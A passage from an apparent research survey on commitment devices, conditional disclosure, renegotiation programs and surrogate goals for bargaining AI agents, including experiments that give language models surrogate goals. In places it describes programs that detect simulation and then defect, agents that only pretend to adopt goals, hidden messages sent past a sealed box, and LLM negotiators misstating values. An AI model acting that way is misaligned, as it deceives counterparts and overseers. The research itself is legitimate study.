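The target must give every type of every party *j* at least what it would expect under punishment:

*x*<sub>j</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>) ≥ max E[*u*<sub>j</sub>(*t*, *a*<sub>j</sub>, *τ*<sub>−j</sub>)].

Here *x*<sub>j</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>) is the payoff party *j* expects from the target when *j*'s type is *t*<sub>j</sub>. On the right-hand side, the other parties follow the punishment plan *τ*<sub>−j</sub>, and party *j* chooses its best action *a*<sub>j</sub> without knowing their types. This is the same participation constraint as in Forges's theorem.

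The theorem is that the parties can reach a payoff in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and meets this constraint. The proof has three parts:

1. **The devices have the information they need.** If everyone submits the agreed device, all types become known, so the devices can carry out the target. If one party submits something else, the others still disclose their types to each other. They can therefore coordinate the punishment while the deviating party learns nothing.
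2. **Deviating doesn't pay.** Whatever a deviating party's device discloses or does, the others punish it. It then expects at most the right-hand side of the inequality, which is no more than the target would have given it.
3. **No other payoffs are possible.** If an equilibrium gave some type less than it could secure against any punishment, that type would do better to submit a device that ignored the others and took its best action.

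The second part relies on withholding information from parties that deviate. If country 2 disclosed everything and then went to war to punish country 1 for submitting the wrong device, country 1 could still attack the weak point.

In the inspection example, the agreed devices could give country 2 a share of 0.74 if it proves to be strong and 0.44 if it proves to be weak, and forbid any attack on the weak point. The countries then don't fight, and each type of country 2 gets 0.06 more than it would have without the agreement. Country 1 expects (0.26 + 0.56)/2 = 0.41, compared with 0.35 from making the low offer.

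### Types that a party can withhold but not fake

The theorem has no incentive compatibility condition. A weak country 2 would much rather have 0.74 than 0.44, so an agreement based on unsupported reports would fail. Under Forges's assumptions, the weak country could submit a strong country's device and collect the larger share. In the conditional disclosure game, the outcome depends on the type that the device discloses, which can only be the country's true type.

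The argument depends on the assumption that a party can withhold its type but not fake it. DiGiovanni and Clifton define a disclosure as a set of types that must contain the party's real type. A party can disclose its exact type, or it can disclose the set of all possible types, which reveals nothing to the others. If it withholds its type, the others punish it, and the participation constraint already ensures that the punishment is no better for it than the target.

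The Myerson–Satterthwaite obstacle no longer applies, for the same reason. A buyer who values an object at 0.8 cannot convincingly claim to value it at 0.7, so the rule doesn't have to pay buyers to be honest.

The parties need both commitment and verification. If they can't verify each other's information, they still face Forges's constraint. Country 2 will also still fear inspection if the parties can verify information but can't commit. The following table combines the theorems with DiGiovanni and Clifton's comparison of weaker kinds of disclosure.

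| What the parties can do, besides making conditional commitments | What guarantees that they can reach a feasible payoff that meets the participation constraint |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The payoff is incentive compatible |
| Disclose their whole type or nothing, unconditionally | The payoff is incentive compatible, or unravelling reveals every type |
| Disclose selected facts, unconditionally | The payoff is incentive compatible for whatever stays hidden after unravelling |
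| Disclose conditionally | Nothing more is needed |

In the two-strength example, conditional disclosure makes the lottery at the true odds possible, so no dispute ends in war. The sides could also choose other targets, such as splitting the prize equally when they are equally matched and otherwise giving the stronger side only 0.56.

Under the second target, a strong side would still rather fight an opponent it knows is weak, but its device commits it before anyone discloses anything. If the sides could back out after disclosure, the devices would have to offer a strong side at least 0.68 against a weak opponent.

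### From exact copies to programs that test behaviour

The devices in the proof recognize only the agreed devices. A program that behaves exactly like an agreed device but has one extra space in its code counts as a deviation, and the other devices punish its owner. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, criticized earlier folk theorems for this reason. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, similarly call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

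Peters and Szentes proposed contracts written in a formal language, in which each contract can refer to a numerical code for every other contract. When everyone knows the payoffs, these contracts also support a folk theorem. With private information, they can generally achieve less than a central designer could. DiGiovanni and Clifton attribute part of this limitation to unconditional disclosure. The contracts can reveal their owners' types and punish those who don't do the same, but they reveal those types even to parties that refuse to cooperate, which can then use the information against the parties punishing them.

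Another solution is to run the other program and see what it does. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes such a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability *ε*, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two copies play each other, each simulation starts another until one copy happens to cooperate without simulating. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back to the start. If *ε* is 0.01, this takes about 100 steps on average. Against a program that always defects, εGroundedFairBot defects 99% of the time. It treats any two programs that behave alike in the same way, even if their code differs.

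A program may need the other parties' private information, called their types, to determine what cooperation requires. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this problem with a program called εGroundedFairSIRBot, where SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". One part of the program decides whether to disclose private information, and another chooses an action. Each part can run both parts of the other programs.

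The action part normally works as follows:

1. It runs the other programs' disclosure parts. If any of them withholds its owner's type, it punishes.
2. If they all disclose, it runs their action parts. If they all carry out the target, it does so as well. Otherwise, it punishes.

The disclosure part runs both parts of the other programs. If those programs all disclose and carry out the target, it discloses its owner's type to everyone. Otherwise, it normally discloses only to parties that disclose to it and join in the punishment, so parties that need to coordinate a punishment can still learn each other's types.

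To keep these simulations from going on forever, all the programs at a given level of simulation share a random number between 0 and 1. If the number for a level is below *ε*, the disclosure parts at that level disclose immediately. An action part skips its second check if the number for its own level or the next one is below *ε*. It then carries out the target as long as the others disclose. All the simulations are sure to end once two levels in a row have numbers below *ε*.

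The programs have to share these numbers because each simulation starts several more. If every simulation drew its own number, a great many simulations would have to stop at the same level by chance. The programs also must not be able to tell how deep in the chain they are, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and then defect in the real dispute.

### How much a cheat can gain

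The random exits leave a small opening for cheats. A party can disclose its type honestly and then break its promise in the rare cases when the others don't check its action. Suppose a party expects *x* if it cooperates, and the largest payoff anyone can get in the game is *u*. With probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>2</sup>, the first two random numbers are both at least *ε*, and the others punish any departure from the agreed behaviour. In the remaining cases, the cheat might get as much as *u*. It therefore expects at most

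(1 − *ε*)<sup>2</sup>*x* + (1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>2</sup>)*u*.

This is at most *x* + *δ*, where *δ* = *u*((1 − *ε*)<sup>−2</sup> − 1). If *ε* is 0.01, *δ* is about 2% of *u*. In the lottery at the true odds, where the whole prize is worth 1, a weak side could raise its expected payoff from 0.35 to at most about 0.363 by cheating.

A smaller *ε* leaves less to gain but makes the simulations much longer:

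| *ε* | Most that a cheat can gain, as a share of *u* | Average number of levels until two in a row are below *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.5% | 110 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 1,001,000 |

Even with two parties, each simulation usually starts two more, so a computer could never finish 10,100 levels if it ran every simulation separately. It would have to store and reuse the result of each distinct simulation. The theorem guarantees that the programs eventually stop, but not within a reasonable time.

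The program can also punish a party that would have cooperated. When the number for the next level is below *ε*, the action part uses shortened versions of the other disclosure parts, which stop as soon as they try to run another program. A party whose program has to run the others before it discloses will therefore be treated as if it had not disclosed. This happens rarely, but punishing a cooperative party by mistake in a military dispute could start a war.

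### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

An agent learns nothing useful from reading a program if the program's owner will run a different one. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this as an obstacle to using their programs in practice. They add that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and that agents from different developers may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

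Language models may make another agent's program easier to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. This falls short of what the proofs require, because an owner could write code that misleads the interpreter.

Verified code also doesn't prove that the types are real. The code may contain a software agent's lowest acceptable offer, but if the private information is the strength of an army, the code contains only what the owner has told the agent. An owner could give its agent inflated troop numbers, and the agent would honestly disclose them. Someone still has to inspect the army, as in the example with the two countries. Conditional disclosure doesn't make that inspection more accurate, though it does make a country more willing to allow it.

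The other devices would also punish a strong party that cannot prove its strength, because they cannot distinguish it from a weak party that is hiding its weakness. The theorem rules out this problem by assuming that every party can disclose its exact type.

### Secrets in the source code

Sharing code so that others can check a promise may reveal the information the promise was meant to protect. A counterpart could read an agent's type from its code, disclose nothing in return, and refuse to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest dividing agents into modules, so that an owner can show the part that governs strategy but not the part that holds private information. This would be difficult for a neural network without clean divisions.

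They also suggest a sealed box:

1. Each agent places a copy of itself in a secure environment, where the copies can read each other's complete code but cannot act on the outside world.
2. The copies work out what the devices would disclose and do.
3. They report only those results to the original agents.
4. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

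The agents have to trust whoever builds the box, but not a mediator's judgement, because the box makes no decisions about the dispute. They also need to detect hidden messages, since a copy could encode a secret in an innocent-looking result. Secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, might reduce the need for trust.

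A box that reported only the final division could protect country 2 even better than the original agreement. From a share of 0.74, country 1 would learn that country 2 is strong, but not where its weak point is. Under the original agreement, country 1 learns the location and promises not to use it. The game in the model ends there, but real countries may have another dispute the following year, and the promise would have to cover that one too.

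### Agreeing on the target outcome

The devices also have to be set to produce the same outcome. If one side's device contains the lottery at the true odds and the other's contains the 0.56 division, neither device recognizes the other, and each punishes the other's owner. Two parties willing to settle and disclose everything can therefore end up at war.

The two sides have a reason to disagree over the target, because a strong side expects 0.65 from the lottery and 0.53 from the 0.56 division, while a weak side expects 0.35 and 0.47. If they negotiate the target after learning their own strength, a side that asks for the 0.56 division suggests that it is weak. They could avoid this by choosing the target before they know how strong they will be, when both options are worth 0.50 to each. The lottery would also give them more reason to arm than the division would.

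The two-country example has a similar problem. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, country 2 gets a share equal to its chance of winning, which would be 0.80 or 0.50 with the numbers used here. Country 1 would then expect 0.35, the same as it gets from making the low offer and sometimes fighting, so country 2 would take the whole gain from peace.

Kalai and colleagues compare the parties to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of possible contracts. The sale happens only if both sign the same one. They are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but fairly likely to if they talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. If the buyer and seller fail to agree, they only lose the sale, but devices with different targets carry out their punishments.

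Programs may not cooperate even if they can read each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers programs that act on beliefs about each other's code. It proves that, whatever those beliefs are, every pure equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when the players submit programs, because they can submit programs that ignore their input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium.

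DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that parties could coordinate on a target in advance or use devices that accept more than one target. But a strong side that knows its opponent's device accepts both the lottery and the 0.56 division can submit a device that accepts only the lottery. A party that accepts any SPI the other side proposes is vulnerable in the same way.

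## When each party has reason to join

In the two-strength example, a side that knows it is strong expects 0.53 from fighting, so it turns down an equal split. Before it knew its strength, it would have accepted the same offer, because it would have expected only 0.38 from fighting, the average of a strong side's 0.53 and a weak side's 0.23.

| When a side can still refuse | What it must expect from joining | Who refuses an equal split |
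|---|---|---|
| Before it knows its own strength | 0.38 | Nobody |
| After it learns its own strength | 0.53 if strong, 0.23 if weak | Strong sides |
| After the terms also reveal its opponent's strength | 0.68 if strong with a weak opponent, 0.38 against an equal, 0.08 if weak with a strong opponent | Strong sides with weak opponents |

A side can have some idea of its own strength and still have reason to sign. If it thinks it will be strong with probability *r* and has no information about its opponent, it expects 0.23 + 0.30*r* from fighting. This exceeds 0.50 only when *r* is above 0.9, so even a side that is fairly confident of its strength would accept half.

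*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford 1985) studies how private information interacts with the timing of commitment. It begins with the argument that parties can reach efficient agreements if they choose a procedure before they observe their private information. This resembles the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who holds which rights at the start.

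Early agreement also makes a fully efficient sale possible. Suppose the buyer's value *b* and the seller's value *s* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under a rule of the type that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet described in 1979, the buyer gets the object whenever *b* is greater than *s*. Either way, the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (*b*² − *s*²)/2, or receives money from the seller if this amount is negative. A buyer that overstates its value gets the object more often but pays more. Both parties do best by telling the truth.

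Before learning its value, each trader expects to gain 1/12 from this rule. A buyer that already knows its value *b* expects to gain *b*²/2 − 1/12, which is a loss if *b* is below about 0.41. A buyer with a value that low would refuse to take part, as would a seller that knows its value is above about 0.59.

### Keeping an early agreement

Signing early doesn't help if a side can withdraw alone once it learns that it is strong. Requiring both sides to consent to any change solves this problem. Suppose the sides vote on whether to replace the equal split with a war, and both must vote yes. A weak side always votes no, so a strong side's vote matters only if its opponent is also strong. War is then worth 0.38 and the split is worth 0.50, so strong sides vote no as well.

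Some agreements would fail such a vote. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, give an example in which everyone might vote to abandon a rule even though it is efficient among rules that keep reports honest. They call a rule durable if it can resist such unanimous rejection, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist.

If the sides could vote after seeing each other's reports, two strong sides would agree to cancel the fight, so the rule under which they fight two times in three would also fail.

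### What a refusal reveals

If refusing an agreement leads straight to war, the refusing party's outcome depends only on the two sides' strength. If refusal leads to more bargaining, the outcome also depends on what the other side infers from the refusal. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1995) models this as a vote on the agreement before it takes effect. What the other side infers from a "no" vote has to be consistent with which types of party would gain by voting no.

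For example, suppose everyone knows that side 1 is weak, only side 2 knows its own strength, and a proposed agreement gives side 2 a share of 0.70. If side 1 learns nothing from a refusal, it offers 0.38, as it would have without the agreement. A strong side 2 would reject that offer and fight, which would give it 0.68, so it prefers to join and get 0.70.

Now suppose side 1 takes a refusal as a sign of strength. Half of all refusals lead to war before the sides can talk. In the other half, side 1 offers 0.80, which splits the savings from peace equally with a strong opponent. A strong side 2 that refuses expects (0.68 + 0.80)/2 = 0.74, while a weak one expects (0.38 + 0.80)/2 = 0.59. Only a strong side gains by refusing, so side 1's inference is correct. To keep strong sides from refusing, the agreement has to offer 0.74, although the ordinary participation constraint requires only 0.68.

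The risk of war makes the refusal informative. If the sides always talked first, a weak side 2 could also get 0.80 by refusing. Both types would then refuse, so side 1 would learn nothing from a refusal and would go back to offering 0.38. A strong side 2 would then do better to join.

Refusing to join can also suggest weakness. Suppose an agreement gives side 2 a share of 0.80 if it demonstrates its strength and 0.50 if it doesn't. A strong side 2 would gladly join, so if side 2 refused, side 1 would assume it was weak and offer it only 0.38.

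### Why a party would add a renegotiation clause

When parties submit programs, each can decide for itself whether to include a renegotiation clause, without voting on a joint agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues show why each party would include the clause even if it doesn't know whether the other will. They assume that each party chooses the program that does best according to its own, possibly wrong, beliefs about the other's program.

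Adding a renegotiation clause changes the outcome only if the other program also has one and both select the same improvement. Each party then does at least as well as it would have done by default. Because the clause never makes a party worse off, the party doesn't need to estimate how likely the other is to have a matching one. The argument assumes that when no renegotiation takes place, the other program treats a program with a clause as it would treat the same program without one. It also assumes that a party will include the clause even if it expects the clause to make no difference.

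### A worked example with demands of 50% and 80%

In DiGiovanni's example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor, agent A demands a 50% say and agent B demands 80%. Suppose that any workable deal gives each agent between 20% and 80%, and that each agent's payoff is its percentage. If the demands clash, a doomsday device goes off and both get 0. The agents can also agree on outcomes that waste part of the total.

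If each clause proposed only its owner's preferred deal, A would propose 50 for each, B would propose 20 for A and 80 for B, and the device would go off. This is the selection problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce it by letting the programs exchange lists of acceptable outcomes:

1. Each program checks that the other can also exchange lists. If it can't, the program plays its default.
2. The programs work out what their defaults would do. Here the demands total 130%, so the device would go off.
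3. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept, all of which must be at least as good for both agents as the default result. Its list can depend on how the other program chooses its own.
4. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that the agents could not jointly improve on within it. If the lists don't overlap, the default result stands.

The lowest payoff that either agent gets in any efficient outcome is 20. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs, 20 for each agent, the Pareto meet minimum. To secure it, each program adds some outcomes to its list:

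| Program | Original list | Outcomes it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 50 for each | 20 for B, and anything from 20 to 80 for A |
| B's | 20 for A and 80 for B | 20 for A, and anything from 20 to 80 for B |

The lists now overlap at 20 for each agent, so the programs choose that outcome instead of the doomsday device. That outcome could be a takeover attempt without doomsday devices, if that is worth 20 to each. Each agent gets as much as it would have got by giving in to the highest demand the other could make.

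A loses nothing by adding these outcomes if B does not respond by bargaining harder. If B's list contains none of them, nothing changes, and if it contains some, A gets at least 20 instead of 0. The added outcomes give B no more than 20, which B could always have got by giving in.

A would take a risk by offering more. Suppose B was going to accept an outcome worth 80 to A and 20 to B. If A's list also included an outcome worth 40 to B, B could remove the first outcome from its own list and get 40 instead.

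A's additions must also depend on what would have happened without them. Suppose the original lists would have led to an outcome worth 50 to A and 10 to B. If A's program always added "20 for each", the rule might pick the added outcome, and A would get 30 less. The program therefore adds only outcomes that give B 20 and A at least 50.

The parties must all use the same rule for picking from the overlap, but they have little reason to fight over which one. They could reach the outcome of one rule under another by shortening their lists to that outcome alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing the rule to agreeing on a programming language. The rule must also be consistent, meaning that adding outcomes at least as good for everyone as the current choice never leads to a choice that is worse for anyone.

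### How much the guarantee is worth

The guarantee matters most when conflict would be worse than surrender. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) uses the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, such programs will avoid annihilation.

The parties may still waste everything they were fighting over. In a game that Macé and colleagues call Costly War, two nations can divide a territory worth 100 in any way, and a war would cost each of them 50. Each nation's worst efficient outcome is to get none of the territory, so the guarantee saves both from the war but doesn't ensure that either gets any land.

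For less destructive conflicts, the guarantee may be worth nothing. In the two-strength example, war is already better than the guaranteed minimum for both sides. A side that surrenders the whole prize gets 0, but even a weak side that fights a strong one expects 0.08.

More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that the parties may end up barely above the minimum even if they improve on the previous outcome in every round. In the example with demands of 50% and 80%, suppose each agent believes that the other will almost certainly concede nearly everything in the last of ten rounds. Each therefore offers as little as it can, perhaps an extra 0.1 per round. They finish with 21 each, although an even split would have given each 50.

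Matthew Rabin showed earlier that parties who can talk before they act get at least this minimum if they correctly predict each other's strategies, but may get less if they don't. Renegotiation programs extend the guarantee to those cases. Macé and colleagues also compare their result with a 2013 proposal by Yudkowsky, which reaches the same minimum if everyone adopts it, though Yudkowsky did not prove that each party would want to adopt it.

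### What the parties have to know and believe

The guarantee depends on four main assumptions:

- **Complete information.** Everyone knows what each outcome is worth to every party and which programs the others could submit.
- **Simultaneous commitment.** The parties choose their programs independently. Neither can influence the other's choice, and neither treats its own choice as important evidence about what the other will choose.
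- **Verifiable counterfactual behaviour.** Each party can check that the other's program is binding and see how it would have responded to a different program. Sauerberg and Oesterheld need a similar assumption for agreements that depend on the parties' defaults.
- **No punishment.** Each party believes that others will not bargain harder because its program offers to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the parties will settle their dispute through programs. They do not explain why a party that would rather keep its plans secret should take part.

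A party must believe that neither those who join nor those who refuse will bargain harder. It can protect itself against those who join by offering a fallback only to opponents whose demands are participation independent, but this doesn't deter an opponent that has no interest in the fallback. The party must therefore believe that such an opponent will treat it the same with or without the fallback clause. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because a program with the clause treats an opponent that refuses exactly as it would have without the clause.

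### Objections to the belief assumptions

In 2024, Macé and colleagues called their assumptions about beliefs mild. DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda takes two objections to them seriously.

James Faville and Lukas Finnveden point out that an opponent may not use all the information it has. A party that adjusts its demands to everything it reads in the other side's program can be exploited, because the other side can write in a high demand and wait for it to yield. The party may therefore prefer to look only at something simple, such as whether the other side uses SPIs. If it thinks parties that use SPIs are softer, it will bargain harder against all of them.

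The game with moderate and high demands shows how much a party could lose this way. Suppose a party makes the high demand 20% of the time, with or without a clause. An outsider sees only that the party has a clause and wrongly assumes that such parties make the high demand just 10% of the time. The outsider then expects 0.58 from a high demand and 0.48 from a moderate one, so it always makes the high demand. The party's expected payoff against this outsider falls from 0.46 to 0.14.

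A fallback worth 0.3 after a clash raises the expected payoff by only 0.032 against another party with a clause. If more than about one opponent in eleven is an outsider of this kind, the party does better without the clause. The outsider has no reason to correct its mistake, because it still gets 0.46, as much as it would from moderate demands. DiGiovanni plans to study how well the guarantee withstands this objection but does not yet have an answer.

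Finnveden also objects that the published program offers its fallback to any opponent that can exchange lists, even one that responds by shortening its own list. In the example with demands of 50% and 80%, suppose B can either accept an even split or hold out for 80. A is certain to accept an even split and will let B have 80 with probability *q*. If holding out could set off the doomsday device, B should hold out only if 80*q* is more than 50, so *q* must exceed 62.5%. With a guaranteed fallback of 20, B should hold out whenever *q* exceeds 50%.

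DiGiovanni responds by making the fallback conditional. A's program could work out which list B would have submitted if A had offered no fallback, and offer the 20 only if B has not removed anything from that list. If B shortened its list because of the offer, it would lose the fallback and risk getting 0 again. DiGiovanni expects this fix to be straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works. The condition would not stop B from submitting the short list to everyone, because that list would then match the one B would have submitted without the offer.

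### When one party commits first

The order of commitments also affects whether a party wants a renegotiation clause. Suppose B publishes a binding demand for 80% before A has chosen its program. Without a clause, A gets 20% if it gives in and nothing if it refuses, so it gives in. If B's program includes a clause with a fallback of 20% for each party, A loses nothing by refusing, and B may end up with only 20%. B therefore has a reason to leave out the clause.

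B can avoid this by offering to renegotiate only if A makes the same demand it would have made of a B without a clause. A would have given in to that B, so it cannot use the fallback to resist. In unpublished work, Macé and colleagues argue that parties who commit one after another would have reason to use such clauses, but only under stronger assumptions about their beliefs. DiGiovanni says the main argument does not seem to require simultaneous commitment, though this needs more careful checking.

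Waiting could cost parties the chance of an agreement if it is harder to give them a reason to join once someone else has committed. Developers could also remove the option by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI system that must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. Its developers could prevent this by allowing that one change when the system cannot consult a human.

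### What is unproved when types are private

A renegotiation clause has to propose an outcome that is at least as good for both sides as the conflict it replaces. If strength is private, a program may not be able to determine which outcomes qualify. In the two-strength example, an equal split is better than war for two strong sides, who would each get 0.50 instead of 0.38. But a strong side facing a weak one would get 0.50 from the split instead of 0.68 in war. Since a strong side has reason to leave the equal split off its list, a weak side may leave it off too to look strong, which makes the lists another report that a party can falsify.

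Macé and colleagues believe that conditional disclosure makes their result easy to extend to private information. The programs would first reveal their owners' types to each other and then renegotiate with full knowledge of the payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues say such an extension should be possible but leave it to future work.

The two existing results do not combine automatically. The conditional disclosure theorem describes an equilibrium in which every party correctly expects the others to submit the agreed device, whereas the renegotiation guarantee is for parties that may misjudge each other. A combined proof would have to show that a party wants to disclose its type and renegotiate even when it is unsure what the others will submit. If the parties cannot verify each other's types, Fey and Ramsay's limits on guaranteed peace still apply.

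Including a clause may reveal something about a party's type, a possibility DiGiovanni and colleagues raise for disputes in which one party commits first. If strong parties have less to fear from conflict, they may be less likely to include a clause, so an opponent may take the clause as a sign of weakness.

A party could then lose more from even a small change in the opponent's estimate than it gains from the clause. In Slantchev and Tarar's model of a single offer, if a clause lowered the opponent's estimate of the probability that a party is strong from 0.60 to 0.50, the offer would fall from 0.68 to 0.38. A weak party would then have good reason to leave the clause out, which would contradict the assumption that nobody bargains harder against a party that offers to renegotiate.

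## Tests with language-model agents

Language models already negotiate for people, and researchers could test whether these models bargain harder against a party that offers to soften conflicts. So far, researchers have mostly studied two simpler questions: whether an agent can treat a harmless threat like a real one, and how often agents mislead each other when they bargain.

### Concession equivalence

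DiGiovanni calls the behaviour that a surrogate goal should produce "concession equivalence". An agent is concession-equivalent if, for any demand, it gives in to a threat against the surrogate goal as often as to an equally credible threat against its principal's real goal. This does not require changing the agent's wider preferences.

The threats have to be equally credible because an agent may reasonably ignore Alice's threat to burn $100 if it doubts she would do it. A difference in the agent's responses is evidence about its goals only if Alice is equally likely to carry out either threat.

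Suppose Bob's market is worth $300 to Alice, and his agent gives in to half of her threats to run hostile advertisements. Each refusal costs her $100, so a threat is worth 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100 to her on average. If the agent gives in to only 20% of her threats to burn money, those threats are worth 0.2 × $300 − 0.8 × $100 = −$20 each on average. An agent that cared equally about both kinds of threat would not treat them so differently, so Alice can infer that Bob's agent only professes its surrogate goal. She then ignores that goal and threatens his business instead.

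Much smaller gaps matter too. If the agent gives in to 45% of the harmless threats, each harmless threat is worth $80 to Alice, so she still prefers the advertisements. She would be indifferent if the harmless threat cost her about $64 instead of $100. A gap in the other direction would deflect her threats, but Bob would lose his market more often.

DiGiovanni's general definition includes a cost ratio, *α*. An agent is *α*-concession-equivalent if it responds to a harmless threat as it would to a real one that costs the threatener *α* times as much to carry out. A ratio above 1 makes the harmless threat more attractive to Alice, which can offset the risk that the agent will not respond as promised.

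### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues, who knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals, tested four ways of making language models concession-equivalent. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, all of which newer generations have since replaced. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the agent's principal. In one, a fraudulent company wants David, who owns a restaurant, to pay for a listing in its directory. Each scenario has three versions:

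- **A real threat:** the company will pay to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant.
- **A harmless threat:** the company will burn the same amount of its own money.
- **A pointless threat:** the company will do something that affects neither goal, such as spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The model can only give in or refuse. The researchers collected 20 answers to each version to estimate how often it gives in.

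The researchers first had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made concession equivalence trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to correct both problems, so the experiment does not show how these models would respond to extortion without them.

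They then compared four methods:

1. **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. **Three separate prompts** divide up the task. The first asks whether the scenario contains a harmless threat. If it does, the second asks the model to rewrite it as the matching real threat. The third asks for a response to the rewritten scenario.
3. **Three prompts with a trained translator** work the same way, but a version of GPT-3.5 trained on 71 of the scenarios does the rewriting.
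4. **Fine-tuning** trains GPT-3.5 further, on examples that pair harmless threats with responses suited to real ones. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

A model told that the other side will only burn money may treat refusal as harmless to its principal. The three-prompt method avoids this by using a fresh conversation for each step, so the conversation in which the model answers the threat doesn't show that the threat was originally harmless. If the method detects and rewrites the threats perfectly, the model must respond to them as it would to real threats.

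The main measure was the squared difference between how often a model gave in to the harmless threat and how often it had originally given in to the real one, averaged over the scenarios. Because the differences are squared, giving in too often in one scenario doesn't cancel out giving in too rarely in another. With only 20 answers per version, two sets of answers from a model with a 50% chance of giving in would typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance alone. The researchers corrected for this, which is why some of their estimates are slightly below zero.

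Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-prompt method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was consistent across models, although the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so the three-prompt method produced usable answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

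A mean squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to an average gap of about 3 percentage points. In the example with Alice, if the agent gave in to 47% of harmless threats instead of 50%, each harmless threat would be worth $88 to her instead of $100. She would still threaten Bob's business unless the harmless threat were cheaper.

### Side effects

A surrogate goal should change only how an agent responds to harmless threats. Kovarik worried that an agent might waste money campaigning against water guns. Similarly, an agent told to care about burnt money might campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but the agent could prevent money from burning.

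| What the researchers checked | Simple prompt | Three prompts | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to real threats | Clear changes | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Giving in to pointless threats | Varied between models | Good results | Generally good results |
| Burning money without a threat | Changes of just over 5 points with step-by-step reasoning, over 10 without | Changes of 1 to 5 points at most, depending on the model | Changes of about 9 points |
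| Mathematics, coding and general knowledge | Worse for some models | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at the standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4, a similarly capable model, did not get worse. The researchers favour the three-prompt method because it had the fewest side effects.

With this method, the surrounding code makes the model act as if it cared about burnt money, whether or not it does. Alice would therefore have to verify that Bob is running that code and will not remove the rewriting step once she has threatened to burn her money. No threatener took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether anyone would trust the agent, and Baumann's concern that an agent might only pretend to have changed remains untested.

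Matching threats and responses would also be harder to find in real disputes. A real threat might draw in a third party when the harmless one would not. A business facing hostile advertisements might respond with advertisements of its own, but it has no obvious equivalent response when the other side burns money instead. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would test concession equivalence from the threatener's side.

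### Bargaining with private values

Studies of ordinary bargaining give more direct evidence about misrepresentation, though the most detailed comparison of language-model agents with people did not let players send messages. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three players trade coloured chips. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Each player proposed three trades per game.

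The study recruited 216 people, who played 144 games. The researchers then repeated the games from the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a statistical program that estimates the other players' values from the trades they accept and refuse. Each kind of player played only against its own kind. Newer models have since replaced both language models.

In games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions of the game, the statistical program achieved 74% to 80% and Gemini 42% to 45%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, while the statistical program asked for more than it offered and was often refused.

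Even without messages, a player could mislead the statistical program by refusing a trade it would have liked, because the program treats every refusal as evidence of the player's values. Qian and colleagues did not try to distinguish strategic refusals from mistakes. They warn that people who realize language models concede easily may bargain harder against them. Faville and Finnveden have a similar worry about parties that offer to renegotiate.

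In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a buyer agent and a seller agent, each with a limit price, played up to six rounds of the auction that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed and wrote to each other in every round. In some trials, one side knew both limits and the other knew only the range its opponent's limit came from. In one such trial, a seller whose limit for a kilogram of rice was $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

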